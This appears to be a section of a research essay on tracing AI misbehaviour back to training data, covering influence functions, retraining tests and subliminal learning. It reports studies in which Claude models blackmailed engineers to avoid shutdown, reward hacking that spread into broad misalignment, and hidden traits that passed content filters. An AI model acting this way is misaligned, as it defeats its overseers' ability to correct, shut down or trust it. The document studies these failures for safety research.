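Influence functions score a group of examples by adding up their individual scores, but real effects can combine differently. Suppose that to deceive a user, a model must both keep track of what the user believes and have a reason to mislead them, and that the rate of deception is proportional to the product of the two. Removing all the text that taught the model either one would then end the deception. Each body of text would get a score of 100%, and the two scores would add up to 200%, even though removing both bodies of text can't eliminate more than 100% of the deception.

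EK-FAC is poorly suited to such cases. Grosse and colleagues write that its curvature approximation can't represent learning in which several weight matrices must change together, as when induction heads form. The effects of narrow fine-tuning can also depend on the rest of the data. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, insecure code caused misalignment only once it made up 75% of the examples. Below that level, removing an insecure example would appear to have no effect on the misalignment rate.

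This rules out statements such as "this source caused 30% of the deception", but researchers can still find a source whose removal makes deception less common, because a retraining test measures the combined effect of all the source's documents. A method can rank groups of documents correctly while getting the sizes of their effects wrong, as Brunet and colleagues' method did with newspaper articles.

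### What pretraining leaves behind

A pretraining document's effect is hard to trace through later training. Grosse and colleagues say their scores help explain why the model could produce a response before fine-tuning, not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it. Fine-tuning adjusts many more parameters than its data can determine, so the result depends heavily on the optimizer and on what the model had already learned. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* extends influence functions to several training stages, but its accuracy test covered only one stage of a model with about 1.6 million scored parameters.

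It doesn't follow that fine-tuning erases what pretraining taught. Anthropic's explanation of a failure in its Claude 4 models assumes the opposite. In fictional tests, these models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behavior.
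- Other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalized badly.
- Safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

They now think the gap was largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's training in good behavior consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model act on its own with software tools.

Several findings support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were partly tied to the name. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow lowered the blackmail rate from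 65% to 19%. These improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. Even the model that wasn't trained on these texts became better behaved during reinforcement learning, so that stage probably wasn't the source of the misbehavior.

This last finding is the best evidence about the cause. The success of the stories is weaker evidence, because stories about good AIs might outweigh a bad habit wherever the model learned it. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude got its expectations from science fiction, but they did not remove science fiction from the pretraining data to test this.

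Other work makes the suspicion more plausible. Science fiction about AIs ranked high in the shutdown case that Grosse and colleagues traced. Tice and colleagues did test removal, and their model chose misaligned actions less often after they filtered out most discussion of AI. This suggests that researchers can detect a diffuse cause in pretraining by removing the whole category of documents.

### Missing data

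Gaps in the training data pose a problem for attribution that the skeptical argument leaves out. Attribution scores the examples in a dataset, and none of them represents what is missing. Influence functions can partly get around this because they also predict the effect of adding a new example. A developer could score candidate examples and look for the kinds that would reduce the failure most.

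Kutasov and colleagues instead found what was missing by training on different datasets. They first used about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very similar to the tests. This lowered the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI's answers also discussed its values and ethical reasons, and to about 1% when they used 85 million tokens of such data.

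Just 3 million tokens of a quite different kind of data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when the team skipped the last step of its procedure, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. Scores based on topic would not capture this difference, since the prompts were the same.

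The experiment also shows that training can hide a problem without fixing it. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests lowered the measured rate of misbehavior but did not improve behavior on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

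Anthropic has also traced a failure to data that was present in training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* cites the company's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the source of the case mentioned earlier, in which certain datasets led Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. Anthropic removed the behavior with further training. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o episode on a combination of changes, including a new reward signal. The laboratories attributed these failures to datasets, a reward signal or a missing kind of training, all of which are broader than a single training example.

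### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get a high reward without doing the task, for example by making a faulty test pass. This is called reward hacking. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment on unrelated tasks.

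Looking at single attempts is a poor way to explain such a failure. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds the flaw by chance. Rewarding that attempt makes the model more likely to exploit the flaw again, and soon thousands of attempts do. Removing the first successful attempt would only delay this, because another would find the same flaw a little later. Removing any one attempt would therefore change little, even though the hacking as a whole may have caused the misalignment.

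The model's attempts change from run to run, but developers choose the environments it trains in, including the tasks, tools and graders. They can repair or remove an environment and train again. If one of 64 environments causes the unsafe behavior, developers can find it in six rounds by training on half of the remaining candidates each time, although each round needs several runs to average out noise. If several environments teach the same behavior, training on either half can produce it, and the search takes longer.

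Anthropic's results suggest that environments are a useful unit for attribution. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat environments that trained Claude to be harmless. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. Training in the altered environments still substantially reduced misbehavior in the blackmail tests and similar tests. Ranking the old attempts could not have led to this change, because almost none of them involved tools.

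### Traits without visible signs

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, at first seems the most serious problem for anyone searching the data. In a typical experiment, a teacher model with a preference for dogs writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers then names dogs more often as its favorite animal. The effect depends on the two models sharing a base model.

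No reader or content filter could detect the preference for dogs in the numbers. Attribution doesn't depend on a text's meaning, so it should be most useful here. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), using Llama, Qwen and Olmo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and three animals for each model. They ranked the data by influence and trained separate students on each tenth. Then they asked every student 200 times for its favorite animal and averaged the results over ten runs.

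The measure of success was the difference between the highest and lowest tenths, divided by the effect of training on all the data. For example, if training on everything raises the rate from 5% to 45%, and the two tenths give 35% and 15%, the result is (35 − 15) / (45 − 5) = 0.5.

Scoring single tokens with EK-FAC gave results from 0.25 to 1.30, so the method found some of the cause in every setting. For Qwen and dogs, the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as the full dataset. Results for entire number sequences were often good for Qwen, but weak for Llama and close to zero for Olmo, except for dogs. Scoring sequences probably worked less well because a few important tokens are scattered over many sequences, so averaging over a sequence dilutes the signal.

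Gradient cosine similarity did worse than EK-FAC, even when the team subtracted the average score for 16 other animals. So we can't assume that such a contrast will always make up for a simple method's weaknesses, or that curvature never matters. In some settings, the tokens with the most negative EK-FAC scores instilled the preference about as well as those with the most positive scores. A filter that removed only the highest-scoring tokens would have left the most negative ones in the data.

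A stronger method compares what several teachers with different preferences would write. The few positions where their next tokens differ are called divergence tokens, and excluding them from training largely stops the transfer. However, a developer who doesn't suspect a hidden preference won't have the other teachers to compare. Influence scores have a similar weakness because they also need a target.

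A developer may be able to find the target by examining the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the model's activations before and after training. It also points out that even a correct trace would not explain how the numbers relate to the behavior. A developer could delete the data without that explanation, but having it would help them avoid the same problem in the next dataset.

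It is also uncertain how much subliminal learning matters for frontier models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappears when all of a model's weights are fine-tuned, and that with LoRA it was strongest at intermediate sizes of the added matrices. If this holds generally, the danger is mostly limited to developers who use LoRA. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle, but finds that traits transfer in consistent clusters, so a student model may pick up a trait related to the teacher's.

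The transfer can also happen through ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano picked up animal preferences from paraphrases that had passed several content filters. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and the study didn't test harmful traits. However, Askin and colleagues' student models did become misaligned from filtered text.

### What scoring and retraining would cost

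Scoring pretraining data is now feasible. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* searched more than 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model without first narrowing down the data. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus takes roughly as much computation as one pretraining run, because both require computing a gradient for every example. The gradients also have to be stored, but they can be reused for many queries.

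Checking whether attribution found the right documents is far more expensive than running it. A test that trains 12 models on the full data, 12 without the identified documents and 12 without a random set would take 36 pretraining runs. No company is likely to do this with a frontier model to explain one failure. Removing the documents only from the end of pretraining is cheaper, but it can't show what would have happened if the model had never seen them.

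Post-training data is a more realistic place to start. Reddy and colleagues scored almost a million examples in about an hour, and repeating a fine-tuning run costs much less than repeating pretraining. If removing the suspected examples doesn't change the behavior, the developer has some reason to examine data from earlier in training. Rosser, a doctoral student at Oxford, plans to automate part of this process by comparing signals from the fine-tuning data and the base model to determine which one a misbehavior came from.

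The skeptic is right that outsiders can't do any of this without the training data. That limits who can check an explanation, but it doesn't prevent a company from finding one. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its blackmail experiments on the original training data, so independent researchers can at most test the same explanation on open models such as Olmo.

### Larger groups and smaller models

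The usual way to handle diffuse causes is to score groups of examples instead of single ones. This works only if the groups match the cause. Suppose the million documents from the first example are spread evenly over 20 sources. Removing one source lowers the failure rate from 10% to 9.5%, and detecting that would still take about 57,000 responses per model and 570 runs per dataset. If all the documents came from one source, removing it would end the failure, and a few runs would be enough.

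Grouping by source works well for data that a developer made or bought, but less well for pretraining data. In OLMo 2's preference pairs, for example, each answer came from a known model. The pretraining texts that ranked high for the shutdown response included a novel about a spaceship, a story about a man in a desert and a description of living with chronic illness. Their sources and topics differ, but all three describe a struggle to keep going.

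Dividing the data by language works no better. When Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish, the English texts that most influenced the original response still influenced the response to the translations, much more strongly in larger models. Sparse autoencoder features might group such texts correctly, because they can respond to the same theme in different settings. Kowal and colleagues got encouraging results from removing feature-based groups, but they tested this on fine-tuning data, not web text.

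Researchers can also run the retraining tests on smaller models, but a small model may learn the same behavior from different texts. For a response about making as many paperclips as possible, the text ranked most influential for the 810-million-parameter model was the word "paper" repeated over and over. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts discussed AIs whose goals conflict with people's, so a test on the smaller model would have identified the wrong data.

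To study a specific failure, researchers should therefore remove the same group of examples from the training data of several models of increasing size. If the effect stays the same or grows with size, they can reasonably expect it in a somewhat larger model. If it shrinks or changes direction, they can't use the small models to predict the effect in the large one.
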